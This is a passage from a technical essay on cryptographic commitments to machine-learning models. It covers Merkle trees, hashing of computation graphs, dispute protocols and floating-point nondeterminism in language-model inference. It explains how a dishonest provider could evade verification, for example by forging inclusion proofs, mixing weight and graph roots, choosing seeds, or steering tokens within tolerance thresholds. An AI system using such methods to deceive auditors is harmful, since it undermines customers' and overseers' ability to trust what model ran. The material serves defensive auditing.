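### Graphs without ordered inputs

Hashing from the inputs is easy because every operator has its inputs in a fixed order. If two multiplications match, the first input of one has to match the first input of the other, so no search is needed. In a general graph, the neighbours of a node have no order, and a program may have to try many ways of pairing them. Deciding whether two such graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes is the graph isomorphism problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that solves it for all graphs.

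Graph libraries such as NetworkX offer a shortcut called Weisfeiler–Leman hashing. Each node starts with a label, such as the name of its operator. In each round, the program replaces every label with a hash of the old label and the sorted labels of the node's neighbours. After a few rounds, it sorts all the labels and hashes the list.

Two different graphs can get the same result even if the underlying hash function is perfect. Consider two networks that each have four inputs and four additions:

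- Network 1 outputs (p + q, q + r, r + s, s + p).
- Network 2 outputs (p + q, p + q, r + s, r + s).

In both networks, every input goes into two additions and every addition has two inputs. So in every round, all inputs share one label and all additions share another. The networks therefore have the same final hash, even though for the input (1, 1, 0, 0) Network 1 outputs (2, 1, 0, 1) and Network 2 outputs (2, 2, 0, 0). A developer could open that hash to either network without finding a collision in SHA-256.

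Numbering the inputs and outputs fixes this example. A developer who also keeps the order of every operator's inputs doesn't need Weisfeiler–Leman hashing. The encoder may sort the two inputs of an addition by their digests, because p + q equals q + p. It must not regroup longer sums, because rounding can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

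### Operator versions

The meaning of an operator's name depends on its version. ONNX publishes its operators in numbered sets and sometimes changes what an operator does. ONNX's *Softmax* describes three versions of the operator, from sets 1, 11 and 13. Before set 13, Softmax flattened its input into a matrix and made each row add up to 1. The axis attribute, which defaulted to 1, marked where the columns began. Since set 13, Softmax has worked along a single axis, by default the last.

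The difference is easy to see with a 2×3×4 tensor of zeros:

| Axis in the file | Each output in set 12 | Each output in set 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

Stating the axis explicitly therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity. A quick test could miss it, because both versions treat an ordinary matrix the same way by default.

The Softmax node is identical in all these cases except for the stated axis. An ONNX file stores the operator-set number once for the whole model, not in each node, so a digest of the nodes alone omits it. A developer could then switch a model from set 12 to set 13 without changing the digest.

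*Update softmax family ops behavior to align with other frameworks* (daquexian, July 2020) proposed the change so that ONNX would match TensorFlow and PyTorch. A reviewer asked for a new version number because the default axis had changed. Software that runs older models still has to implement the old behaviour, and some of it did so incorrectly. onnxruntime's *[WebNN] Correct behavior of Softmax < opset 13* fixed the error in the part of ONNX Runtime that uses WebNN, an interface for running neural networks in a web browser.

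Like Softmax, other ONNX operators have more than one version. The ONNX operator index lists six versions of Gemm, its general matrix multiplication. An encoder should therefore hash each operator's name together with its operator-set number and its domain, which identifies who defines the operator. If a company defines its own operators, the commitment also has to cover their code. In a PyTorch graph, the targets are functions in the installed library, so the commitment should state the library's version.

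Software can also ignore an attribute that is set correctly in the file. ONNX's Gelu operator, an activation function like ReLU, has an attribute that selects either an exact formula or an approximation. For an input of 1, the exact formula gives about 0.84134 and the approximation about 0.84119. huenwei-arch reported a bug in which TVM, a compiler for neural networks, ignored the attribute and always used the exact formula. Checking the model's digest wouldn't have revealed this, because the file was correct.

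### TensorFlow's fingerprint for saved graphs

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a fingerprint for its SavedModel format that deals with several of these problems. Song (2022), in *SavedModel Fingerprinting*, explains that users wanted to trace where models came from and count how many were in use. The design has five hashes:

- one of the model file as it is on disk
- one of the graph
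- one of the signatures, which in TensorFlow describe the functions that a server can call
- one of the object structure that Python uses to load the model
- one of the checkpoint, which holds the weights.

Saving the same TensorFlow model twice in a row produces two different files. TensorFlow adds a counter to the names of variables and functions, and the counter keeps rising while the program runs. The order of the functions can also change, because Protocol Buffers don't guarantee the order of a map. The software is therefore meant to remove the counters and other accidental differences before it hashes the graph, signatures and object structure, so that these three hashes match across the two copies even though the file hashes differ.

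Song calls two models isomorphic if all three of their program hashes match, and says they should effectively behave the same. This can be true only if their weights also match, since the program hashes don't cover the checkpoint. TensorFlow's *tf.saved_model.experimental.Fingerprint* describes an identifier, the "singleprint", that combines the three program hashes with the checkpoint hash. The singleprint omits the file hash because immaterial changes affect that hash.

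The fingerprint isn't a cryptographic commitment. Each hash has only 64 bits, which Song justifies by saying that the consequences of a collision are "not so terrible". Even an ideal 64-bit hash would yield a collision after about four billion attempts, which a laptop can make in minutes. If the fingerprint doesn't match the model file in the same folder, TensorFlow is designed to log a warning but still load the model.

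Song doesn't promise that the same program will always have the same fingerprint either. That depends on the type of hash, and the design document doesn't specify whether a fingerprint stays the same after a model is loaded and saved again. Its list of things that change between runs is explicitly incomplete. If the software misses one of them, two copies of the same graph will have different program hashes.

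## Merkle trees over the parts of a model

To check a model against a plain hash, a verifier needs the whole file, even if only one matrix is in question. A Merkle tree removes this requirement. The developer hashes each part of the model separately, then hashes the digests together in pairs until only one is left. This last digest, the root, commits to all the parts, and a verifier can check any one part against it with a short proof.

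### A tree with four leaves

The toy network has four parts: the matrices a, b and z, and the computation graph g. Let each letter stand for the encoded bytes of that part. The developer first hashes the parts, which are the leaves of the tree:

A = H(a), B = H(b), Z = H(z), G = H(g)

Next, the developer joins neighbouring digests and hashes each pair, then does the same with the two results:

P = H(A‖B), Q = H(Z‖G)

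R = H(P‖Q)

The developer publishes the root R. To open only b, the developer sends b and an inclusion proof consisting of A and Q, the sibling digests on the path from b to the root. The verifier hashes b to get B, hashes A‖B to get P, hashes P‖Q, and compares the result with R. Because b is the second leaf, A goes to the left of B and Q to the right of P. The verifier does not need a, z or g.

Now suppose that a dishonest developer manages to open the second leaf to both b and a different matrix b′. The second opening comes with its own siblings A′ and Q′, and it leads to the digests B′ = H(b′) and P′ = H(A′‖B′). Both openings end at R, so the verifier can work down from there:

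1. H(P‖Q) = H(P′‖Q′). If the two inputs differ, they are a collision. Otherwise P = P′.
2. H(A‖B) = H(A′‖B′). If these inputs differ, they are a collision. Otherwise B = B′.
3. H(b) = H(b′), and b and b′ are different, so they are a collision.

One of the three steps must produce a collision. A deeper tree only adds more steps of the same kind. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) calls this property position binding. The proof assumes that both openings are for the same position in trees with the same number of leaves, because otherwise the two paths could have different lengths.

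Inclusion proofs stay short even for large models. A 16 GiB weight file has 2^34 bytes, so cutting it into chunks of 1 MiB (2^20 bytes) gives 2^14 = 16,384 leaves. A proof contains one 32-byte sibling digest for each of the 14 levels below the root, or 448 bytes in total. All the digests in the tree together take up just under 1 MiB. With 1 KiB chunks, a proof would grow only to 768 bytes, but the digests would take up about 1 GiB.

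### Different lists with the same root

The tree above hashes leaves and pairs of digests in the same way, which makes its root ambiguous. A tree with only two leaves, the 64-byte strings A‖B and Z‖G, also has root R, because H(A‖B) = P and H(Z‖G) = Q. A developer could therefore open R to either the four parts of the toy network or these two strings, without finding a collision. If the leaves held raw 32-bit weights, each string would encode a 4×4 matrix of random-looking numbers.

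Such numbers could be useful to an attacker, since the same flaw is exploitable in Bitcoin. Bitcoin puts the transactions of each block into a Merkle tree, and a transaction of exactly 64 bytes can also be read as a pair of digests. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* (2025) describes how an attacker could forge inclusion proofs for transactions that don't exist. Core Chain, a separate system, relies on such proofs, and the attacker could use forged ones to remove everyone's voting power.

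The repair is domain separation, which means tagging hash inputs by kind. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify a Merkle tree for public logs of web certificates. It puts the byte 00 in front of every leaf and the byte 01 in front of every pair of digests:

leaf digest = H(00‖d), node digest = H(01‖left‖right)

No input can now be both a leaf and a pair. In the example, the two-leaf tree contains H(00‖A‖B) where the four-leaf tree contains H(01‖A‖B), so the roots differ. The standard, RFC 9162, uses the same two bytes as the version it replaced, RFC 6962, for which pkg.go.dev's *rfc6962* (2025) lists them as constants. Bitcoin's newer taproot trees also use slightly different hash algorithms for different parts of the tree, according to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*.

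A second error concerns rows with an odd number of digests. Bitcoin repeats the last digest so that it has a partner. For the list [a, b, z], the root is therefore

H(H(A‖B) ‖ H(Z‖Z))

which is also the root of [a, b, z, z]. Tags don't help here, because both lists consist of ordinary leaves. If the leaves were the layers of a network that simply multiplies by each matrix in turn, the two lists would be different networks. For x = (1, 1), the first outputs (9, 6) and the second (27, 18).

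This flaw, known as CVE-2012-2459, let an attacker cut Bitcoin users off from new transactions. The attacker took a valid block, repeated some of its transactions in a way that preserved the root, and passed it on. The recipient's software rejected the altered block and remembered its hash as invalid. It then ignored the genuine block, which had the same hash. In *Add warning about the merkle-tree algorithm duplicate txid flaw*, petertodd (2014) proposed a comment in the source code to stop people from copying the design. Another developer explained in the discussion that Bitcoin fixed the flaw by treating any block with duplicate transactions as if its root were wrong.

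That fix doesn't suit model files, because two chunks can legitimately be identical, for example if both contain only zeros. Laurie and colleagues avoid duplication. In a tree with n leaves, the left subtree holds k leaves, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, and the right subtree holds the rest. For [a, b, z], the left subtree contains a and b, and z is alone on the right. The number of leaves determines the shape of the tree, and [a, b, z, z] gets a different root.

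Padding can cause the same problem as duplication. In one of their methods, Gan and Ghodsi copy all of a model's tensors into one long buffer and pad it to a whole number of blocks. If the padding is all zeros, a model whose last tensor ends with a few extra zeros can have the same digest. The hash input therefore has to include the buffer's length before padding.

### The position and number of leaves

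Even with tags, a verifier who doesn't know how many leaves the tree has can accept an inclusion proof for the wrong leaf. In the certificate-log tree for [a, b, z], with leaves that contain no names, the proof for z is a single digest, the one that combines a and b. Suppose a verifier believes that the tree has two leaves and asks for the second, expecting b. The company sends z and presents the combined digest as the digest of the first leaf. The verifier can't tell whether a sibling digest comes from a leaf or from a pair of leaves, so it computes the correct root and accepts z, and the toy network would run with z in place of b.

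The developer should therefore publish the number of leaves with the root. The checking procedure of Laurie and colleagues takes this number as an input. If the verifier enters three, the procedure requires two siblings for the second leaf and rejects the company's proof.

*OVIG*, the protocol for checking training runs, puts the position into the leaf itself. For a list X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, the leaves are

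H(0‖X₀), H(1‖X₁), H(2‖X₂), …

This rule passes some of the tests above but not all of them:

- **Wrong position.** In the list [a, b, z], z appears in the tree only as H(2‖z). A company that presents it as item 1 needs H(1‖z), which isn't there.
- **Repeated last leaf.** In [a, b, z, z], the last leaf is H(3‖z), not a second copy of H(2‖z), so the root changes.
- **Pair read as a leaf.** The formula has no tag. If the number takes eight bytes, a 56-byte chunk produces an input of 64 bytes, the same length as a pair of digests. To pass off a pair as a leaf with a given number, a developer has to find a digest that starts with that number. This takes about 2^64 attempts, which is difficult but far from the 2^128 needed for a collision.
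- **Number of leaves.** Nothing in a leaf shows whether another one follows.

For the training run, OVIG closes both remaining gaps by publishing the number of training steps and the stride, which is the number of steps between consecutive saved states. A run of 10,000 steps with a stride of 2,000 has six saved states, counting the first and the last. The number of saved states fixes the depth of the tree, so nobody can present a pair as a leaf. The published task lists no separate chunk count for the initial model or the dataset, so a developer who reuses the formula for those should add a count and a tag.

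OVIG relies on position binding. A committee reruns randomly chosen intervals of the training and compares the results with the saved states. The end of each interval and the start of the next are the same leaf, so the company can't show one state as the end of an interval and a more convenient one as the start of the next.

Bertoni, Daemen, Peeters and Van Assche, who designed the hash function SHA-3, worked out general conditions for secure tree hashing. Their Sakura coding is a way of formatting hash inputs that meets these conditions for trees of any shape:

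- Anyone who has the hash inputs can reconstruct the tree from the root down, without outside information.
- The inputs contain every bit of the message.
- The input that produces the root is recognisable as the last one.

A tree that meets all three conditions behaves like an ideal hash function if the hash function inside it does. The certificate-log tree meets the first two, which is enough for binding when somebody opens the whole list. It doesn't meet the third, because the root of [a, b] reappears inside the tree for [a, b, z]. Anyone who knows that root and z can compute the larger tree's root without knowing a or b. This would matter to someone who used the root as a secret key, for example, but it doesn't help anyone open a commitment to two different models.

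Certificate logs use Merkle trees to show that they have only added entries. A model developer could do the same when adding an adapter. If the base model has 16,384 chunks and the adapter adds at most that many after them, the new root is H(01‖old root‖adapter digest). The 32-byte adapter digest is then enough to prove that the base model is unchanged.

### What a tree adds for a model

A Merkle tree lets a developer reveal one layer and keep the rest private. Gan and Ghodsi suggest using a separate digest for each layer to record fine-tuning, in which developers often change some layers and freeze the others. An auditor can then confirm that the frozen layers stayed the same.

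However, an inclusion proof also reveals the digests of neighbouring parts, which may let outsiders guess the parts themselves. The proof for b in the four-leaf tree contains A = H(a), and there are only 256 candidates for a if its entries are whole numbers from 0 to 3. The developer can prevent this by adding a different salt to each leaf. A single salt for all leaves would fail because the first opening would reveal it.

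Short proofs also reduce the data and computation needed for random checks. If a server has altered 1 per cent of the 16,384 chunks in its copy, a verifier who asks for 300 random chunks has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the server has altered only one chunk, the chance falls to 1.8 per cent, so random checks are a poor defence against small, targeted edits.

Two people whose roots differ can find where their copies differ by comparing the two digests below the root, moving to the half that doesn't match, and repeating. For 16,384 chunks, this takes 14 rounds and 28 digests from each side. The method works poorly if somebody has inserted data. Making the header of a weight file eight bytes longer, for example, shifts everything after it, so nearly every chunk changes. A tree with one leaf per tensor doesn't have this problem.

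A tree can also be hashed faster than a single file, because many processors can hash its leaves at once, while SHA-256 has to process a file from start to end. According to Gan and Ghodsi, sequential hashing of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds. On a graphics card, their tree method was up to 269 times as fast as sequential hashing with SHA-3, but at most about 30 times as fast with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions that speed up sequential SHA-256.

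They tried three ways of cutting a model into 8,192-byte blocks. Copying all tensors into one buffer before hashing took 8,623 MB of additional memory for GPT2-XL, as much as the model itself. Hashing the tensors in place took 54 MB. In the first method, a block can contain the end of one tensor and the start of the next, while in the second, every tensor starts a new block. The same model can therefore have different roots, so a developer has to publish the cutting rule and block size with the root.

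### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

Trees can also help two parties settle a disagreement about a computation. TAO, the protocol of Yao and colleagues, uses its separate weight and graph roots, r_w and r_g, for this purpose. For each request, the company that runs the model posts

C₀ = H(r_w ‖ r_g ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ meta)

Here x is the input, y is the output, and meta describes the run and states how long others have to object. If nobody objects in that time, the result becomes final. The company can't later claim that it received a different input, gave a different output or used a different pair of roots.

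Anyone who can rerun the model may challenge the result. The dispute then proceeds in rounds:

1. The company cuts the ordered list of operators into two slices. For each slice, it publishes the first and last positions, the digests of the data that enters and leaves, and inclusion proofs for the operators and weights.
2. The challenger reruns the computation and names the first slice with a wrong result. This also means accepting the data that enters that slice.
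3. The company cuts the chosen slice in two, and the process repeats until one operator is left.

Here "wrong" means outside the published error tolerance. At the end, the two sides agree on the last operator and its inputs, and somebody has to check only that step.

The toy network's graph has seven nodes: x, a, matmul, relu, b, matmul_1 and output. Suppose the company skips the ReLU for x = (1, −1) and returns (−1, −2) instead of (1, 0). It first cuts the list after relu, the fourth node. The first slice should produce (1, 0), but the company's record contains (1, −2), so the challenger names that slice. The challenger names the slice with matmul and relu in the second round and names relu alone in the third. Both sides accept (1, −2) as its input, and ReLU turns this into (1, 0), so the company loses.

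Since each round halves the list, n operators take about log₂ n rounds. Yao and colleagues tested models with between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. Disputes took 11 rounds for the image classifier ResNet-152 and the language model BERT-large, 12 for the image generator Stable Diffusion and 13 for the language model Qwen3-8B. For BERT-large, cutting the list into 12 slices per round instead of two reduced this to about three rounds. Over a whole dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the model once, since each round covers only part of the previous slice.

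Inclusion proofs alone don't show that a slice is complete. The company could omit node 4 by presenting nodes 1 to 3 and nodes 5 to 7, all of which would be under r_g. The last multiplication uses the ReLU's result, but the company could declare that result to be data from outside the slice. Whoever judges the dispute therefore has to check that the slices cover every position without gaps, which again requires a known number of leaves.

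### Whether to join the weight and graph roots

If a verifier checks the two roots separately, a company can mix parts of different models. For example, a laboratory might approve two models with matrices of the same sizes: the toy network, and a model with different weights and no ReLU. A company could then run the toy network's weights on the second model's graph. Both roots would be on the laboratory's list and every inclusion proof would be valid, but nobody would have tested the toy network without its ReLU.

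The simplest fix is to publish one value for each model:

C = H(02 ‖ r_w ‖ r_g)

The new tag 02 keeps anyone from mistaking this for an ordinary pair inside a larger tree. Opening C to a different pair of roots would require finding a hash collision. The developer can add the digest of the execution specification as a third item.

Instead of joining the roots, a developer can list them as a pair in one signed statement, as long as verifiers look up the pair and not each root by itself. Yao and colleagues record the roots as a pair when the owner registers the model. C₀ includes both roots, but the company chooses what to put into C₀, so the verifier still has to compare the pair with the register to check that someone approved the combination.

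Fine-tuned versions of a model usually have the same graph and therefore the same r_g, so keeping the roots visible lets anyone see that only the weights differ. Joining the roots doesn't repair a faulty leaf, such as one that omits the tensor's name.

### Flat hashes, lists, trees and lattice hashes

If every verifier downloads the whole model anyway, a flat hash of the whole file is enough and is simpler than a tree. A list with one digest per file suits a model that comes in a few files. For 30 files, the digests take 960 bytes, and a verifier who has the list can check each file without further proof. The list must also fix the file names and the number of files.

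A lattice hash turns each chunk, together with its position, into a list of 16-bit numbers. It then adds up these lists number by number and drops anything above 16 bits. To update the result after one chunk changes, the developer subtracts the old chunk's numbers and adds the new ones. For the 16 GiB file in 16,384 chunks, the four methods compare as follows:

| | Size of published value | Data needed to check one chunk | Work after one chunk changes |
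|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hash | 32 bytes | The whole file | Hash again from that chunk to the end |
| List of digests | 512 KiB | The chunk | Hash one chunk |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | The chunk and 448 bytes | Hash one chunk and 14 pairs |
| Lattice hash | 2 KiB in a common version | The whole file | Hash the old and new chunks, subtract and add |

A lattice hash can't provide inclusion proofs, because anyone can subtract the numbers for an arbitrary chunk from the total and claim the remainder belongs to the rest of the model. The order of addition doesn't matter, which is useful for training data that arrives shuffled. Gan and Ghodsi use lattice hashes for such data and keep a separate running total for each data supplier.

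They also offer a lattice hash for models, but they describe it inconsistently. According to the text, the hash of each block includes the block's number, which prevents reordering. The printed algorithm for hashing layer by layer includes only the layer's number, so two blocks in the same layer could be swapped without changing the digest. If each row of the toy network's b were a block, swapping the rows would change the output for (1, 1) from (3, 2) to (2, 3).

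Their digest is also short. It has 32 numbers of 16 bits (64 bytes), whereas LtHash, the design they follow, normally has 1,024 numbers. An attacker could take a tampered model, prepare many variants of each block by changing the last bits of some weights, and look for a combination whose hashes add up to the published digest. For a 256 MiB model with 32,768 blocks, the generalised birthday attack would need roughly 2^47 steps to find one, which a well-equipped attacker could manage. The attack would produce a substitute for an honest developer's model, so it defeats even second-preimage resistance. A tree built with SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness.

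Newer designs replace the hash function inside the tree. If a node has more than two children, an ordinary inclusion proof needs the digests of all the other children at every level. For one of 16,384 chunks, the proof grows from 448 bytes with two children per node to 8,128 bytes with 128. In a Verkle tree, each node is an algebraic commitment to its children, and a short proof can verify the child at one position without the digests of the others. Baser and colleagues extend this to commitments over grids of numbers and call the resulting structures Terkle trees.

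In their tests with 64 children per node and 16.8 million leaves, verification took 17 seconds for a Merkle tree, 63 milliseconds for a Verkle tree and 12 milliseconds for a Terkle tree. The Merkle tree's time is hard to explain, because one proof in such a tree has 4 × 63 = 252 sibling digests, which a laptop can hash in well under a millisecond. A binary tree with the same number of leaves would need only 24. Merkle trees were the fastest to build, about 100 times faster than Verkle trees at the largest size.

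The algebraic trees also require more trust than a Merkle tree, which needs only a collision-resistant hash function. Somebody has to generate the algebraic trees' public parameters from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could open a commitment to false values.

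## Where commitment and behaviour come apart

A commitment fixes a model's function only if everyone runs the model under the same execution specification. Otherwise, two honest companies can load the same committed file and get different answers to the same question. Two files with different digests can also compute exactly the same function.

### The order of additions

Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Near 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart. As a result,

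(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

10^8 + (−10^8 + 1) = 0

In the second line, −10^8 + 1 should be −99,999,999, but the computer has to round this to −10^8, and the 1 disappears.

The toy network doesn't have this problem, because each of its sums has only two terms, and swapping them never changes the result. A layer of a language model adds thousands of products for every number it outputs. A graphics processor (GPU) often splits such a sum into parts, adds up each part and then combines the results. For 4,096 terms, one kernel might use 4 parts of 1,024 terms and another 32 parts of 128.

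The split depends partly on the type of GPU, because software libraries pick the kernel that suits the hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search for the fastest kernel settings on three Nvidia GPUs. The search selected the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape. Tensor cores, the matrix multiplication circuits in modern GPUs, also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

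The split also depends on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When there are few requests, the kernel may split each sum into more parts to keep the whole GPU busy. A customer's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the service at that moment.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, argues that a language model's answers vary mainly because the batch size changes with the server's load, and rarely because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore repeat its answers, but customers don't control what other customers send. If the kernels' results depend on the batch size, an execution specification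 that lists only the GPU, the software versions and the number format does not determine the output.

### How far the outputs diverge

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt can still produce different text, because a tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of the two highest scores when they are nearly equal. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may change too. People often assume that greedy decoding gives the same text for the same prompt, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), model evaluations and regression tests rely on this assumption.

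Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Changing the hardware has a larger effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks, using three GPUs. The text a model produced differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

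Changing the number format can change a model's output, even on one GPU. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in bfloat16 and float16 and got different text for between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts. Different wording often leads to the same conclusion, but for one model, 19 per cent of answers to school mathematics problems switched between right and wrong.

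Bfloat16 is especially prone to such changes because it has only 8 significant bits. Between 16 and 32, its values are 0.125 apart, so the two leading tokens can easily get the same score. Du and colleagues found an exact tie in 30 of the 59 prompts on which one small model diverged.

Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1 per cent of them, so the leading token there was at most about 10 per cent more likely than the next. Switching GPUs typically moved the gap by 0.06 in bfloat16. By a rough calculation, this changes about 0.3 per cent of tokens, so a 300-token answer has about a 60 per cent chance of diverging somewhere. In float32, the gap typically moved by only 0.00002 to 0.00004. Extra precision makes changes rarer in proportion to the rounding error, but does not rule them out, because some gaps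 are smaller still.

### Making every computer add in the same order

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. When multiplying two matrices, the GPU may compute the entries of the result in parallel and in any order, but it must add the products within each entry one after another. The floating-point standard IEEE 754 prescribes the result of each addition, so every GPU that follows the standard gets the same bits.

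This uses the hardware less efficiently. Running a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 58 per cent longer on an A100 GPU and 218 per cent longer on the weaker T4. RepOps also supports only float32 and a single GPU, while the largest models run on many GPUs in lower precision.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size, but the order may still differ on another GPU or software version. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these kernels, compared with 26 without them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on these kernels.

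Cooper and colleagues make the order of addition independent of the batch size and the GPU. Their ReproFuse kernels avoid tensor cores, split each long sum at places that depend only on the sizes of the matrices, and combine the parts in a fixed order. In seven test multiplications, three types of GPU produced identical bits. The researchers didn't rewrite the other parts of the model, such as attention, so the GPUs' outputs could still differ. In 11 of 12 full tests, all three GPUs produced the same text for every problem. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem because one GPU's attention kernel rounded differently where two tokens were almost tied.

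ReproFuse and RepOps add numbers in different orders, so their results may differ. An execution specification that only requires "deterministic kernels" is therefore too vague. It has to name the library and version, or define the order of additions.

Raising precision without fixing the order of operations is a weaker remedy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* proposes LayerCast, which stores weights in bfloat16 but calculates in float32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, up to 0.51 per cent of problems still diverged. That may be good enough for comparing research results, but a company accused of cheating could blame a rare rounding difference.

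### Integer arithmetic

Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order of the terms doesn't affect the total as long as it fits into the space reserved for it. A 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products of 8-bit numbers, which is enough for most layers.

If the total doesn't fit in the available bits, the result depends on how the hardware handles overflow. On many processors, the total wraps around from the largest value to the smallest, and the order of the additions still makes no difference. On others, it stops at the largest value, so the order can change the result. For example, with 8-bit totals, whose maximum is 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. The execution specification therefore has to include the overflow rule.

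The commitment also has to specify how the software rounds 32-bit totals back to 8 bits for the next layer, and which integer formulas replace functions such as softmax. Yao and colleagues note that most systems that cryptographically prove a neural network's computation already encode its numbers as integers. But the integer model doesn't compute the same function as the floating-point original, so a laboratory has to test the integer version if customers will use that one.

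### Accepting results within a tolerance

TAO, the protocol of Yao and colleagues, keeps the ordinary fast kernels and accepts small differences. A judge could use the worst-case rounding error as the limit. If a computer adds x₁ to xₙ one after another and gets ŝ instead of the exact sum s, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is 2^−24 for float32. For the terms 10^8, −10^8 and 1, this allows an error of about 24. The honest results 0 and 1 both pass, but so does an invented result of 20.

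Real rounding errors are usually much smaller, because positive and negative ones partly cancel. Yao and colleagues therefore measured them on RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100 GPUs. They ran each model on 50 inputs and compared every operator's output between each pair of GPUs. For each operator, they recorded how the differences were distributed, took the largest value at each percentile, and tripled it as a safety margin. The developer commits to the resulting thresholds together with the weights and the graph.

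They used the four models from their tests of the dispute procedure. They report that the measured thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than worst-case bounds for the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B. For ResNet-152, typical errors of both kinds were around 0.00001, so measuring helped much less. The settings the protocol needs slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 per cent, a far smaller slowdown than RepOps causes.

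Yao and colleagues also tried to cheat by adding small errors to the results of many operators, looking for a combination that would make the model choose a different class or token. None of these attacks on three models succeeded within the measured thresholds, even after they loosened the thresholds threefold. Up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded within a probabilistic version of the worst-case bounds, which is tighter than the formula above. None of 1,000 honest runs caused a false alarm.

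These results are less reassuring for generated text than they look. The attackers drew each target token at random from a fifth of the candidates, so most targets scored far below the top token. For the closest fifth on Qwen3-8B, the attacks narrowed the gap between the target and the top token by 0.77 on average, about 4 per cent of the distance needed. A dishonest company could instead target the second-best token. In the models that Cooper and colleagues measured, that token was within 0.1 of the top one at about 1 per cent of positions, or about ten times in an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the company could move the gap by 0.77, it could probably choose either token at those positions and so steer the answer.

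Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for near ties, such as picking the token that comes first in a set order. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but GPUs can still disagree. Suppose the rule is to pick the lowest-numbered token within 0.01 of the highest score. If one GPU calculates a gap of 0.0099 and another 0.0101, they may pick different tokens, because the rule has only moved the critical gap from 0 to 0.01. Du and colleagues tried a similar rule, which rounded close scores to fixed steps and picked the lowest-numbered token, but it did not improve agreement between bfloat16 and float16.

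The measured thresholds also hold only for the hardware and software used to measure them. A new GPU or kernel can push honest results over the threshold until the developer measures again. All the tests used float32. In bfloat16, the gaps between scores shift thousands of times as much, so a service using bfloat16 would probably need much looser thresholds.

A commitment combined with a tolerance still fixes the weights and the graph, but it allows a range of outputs for each input instead of a single one. Yao and colleagues expect undeclared quantisation or a swapped model to fall far outside that range, so a tolerance is a good defence against a company that wants to save money, but a weaker one against a company that wants to change a few words in an output.

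### What else the execution specification has to fix

Exact arithmetic is of little use if the model receives different numbers in the first place. For a language model, the specification has to cover at least the following:

- **Tokenizer.** This includes the vocabulary, the rules for cutting text and any clean-up beforehand. For example, text can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Some tokenizers convert one form into the other, and some don't.
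- **Chat template and system prompt.** The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, this alone made up to 37.6 per cent of prompts diverge, which looked like a hardware problem. The specification should either fix the date or treat it as part of the input.
- **Sampling rule.** Most services pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. The rule includes the temperature, any filters that exclude unlikely tokens, the order in which the software applies them, and the condition for stopping.
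- **Seed.** This number starts the random number generator. The specification also has to name the generator and say how its output selects a token. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the generator returns 0.6. A program that goes through the tokens in this order picks the second, while one that starts with the least likely picks the first.
- **Adapters.** Suppose an adapter adds 1 to the top left entry of a in the toy network. The output for (1, 1) changes from (3, 2) to (4, 2), although the file with the original weights is still the same. Merging an adapter into the weights can also round differently from applying it separately.
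- **Model code.** Custom code can change any step, and so can the version of each operator in the library that runs the graph.

A company that picks the seed after reading the question can try thousands of seeds and send the answer it likes best. If the customer picks it instead, they could search for a seed that makes the model say something embarrassing. The two can choose the seed together. The company first publishes a salted commitment to a random number, the customer then sends another random number, and the seed is the digest of both numbers.

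Some of these items, especially the system prompt, may be trade secrets. The developer can include a salted digest of the prompt in the specification and open it only to an auditor.

### Quantised copies

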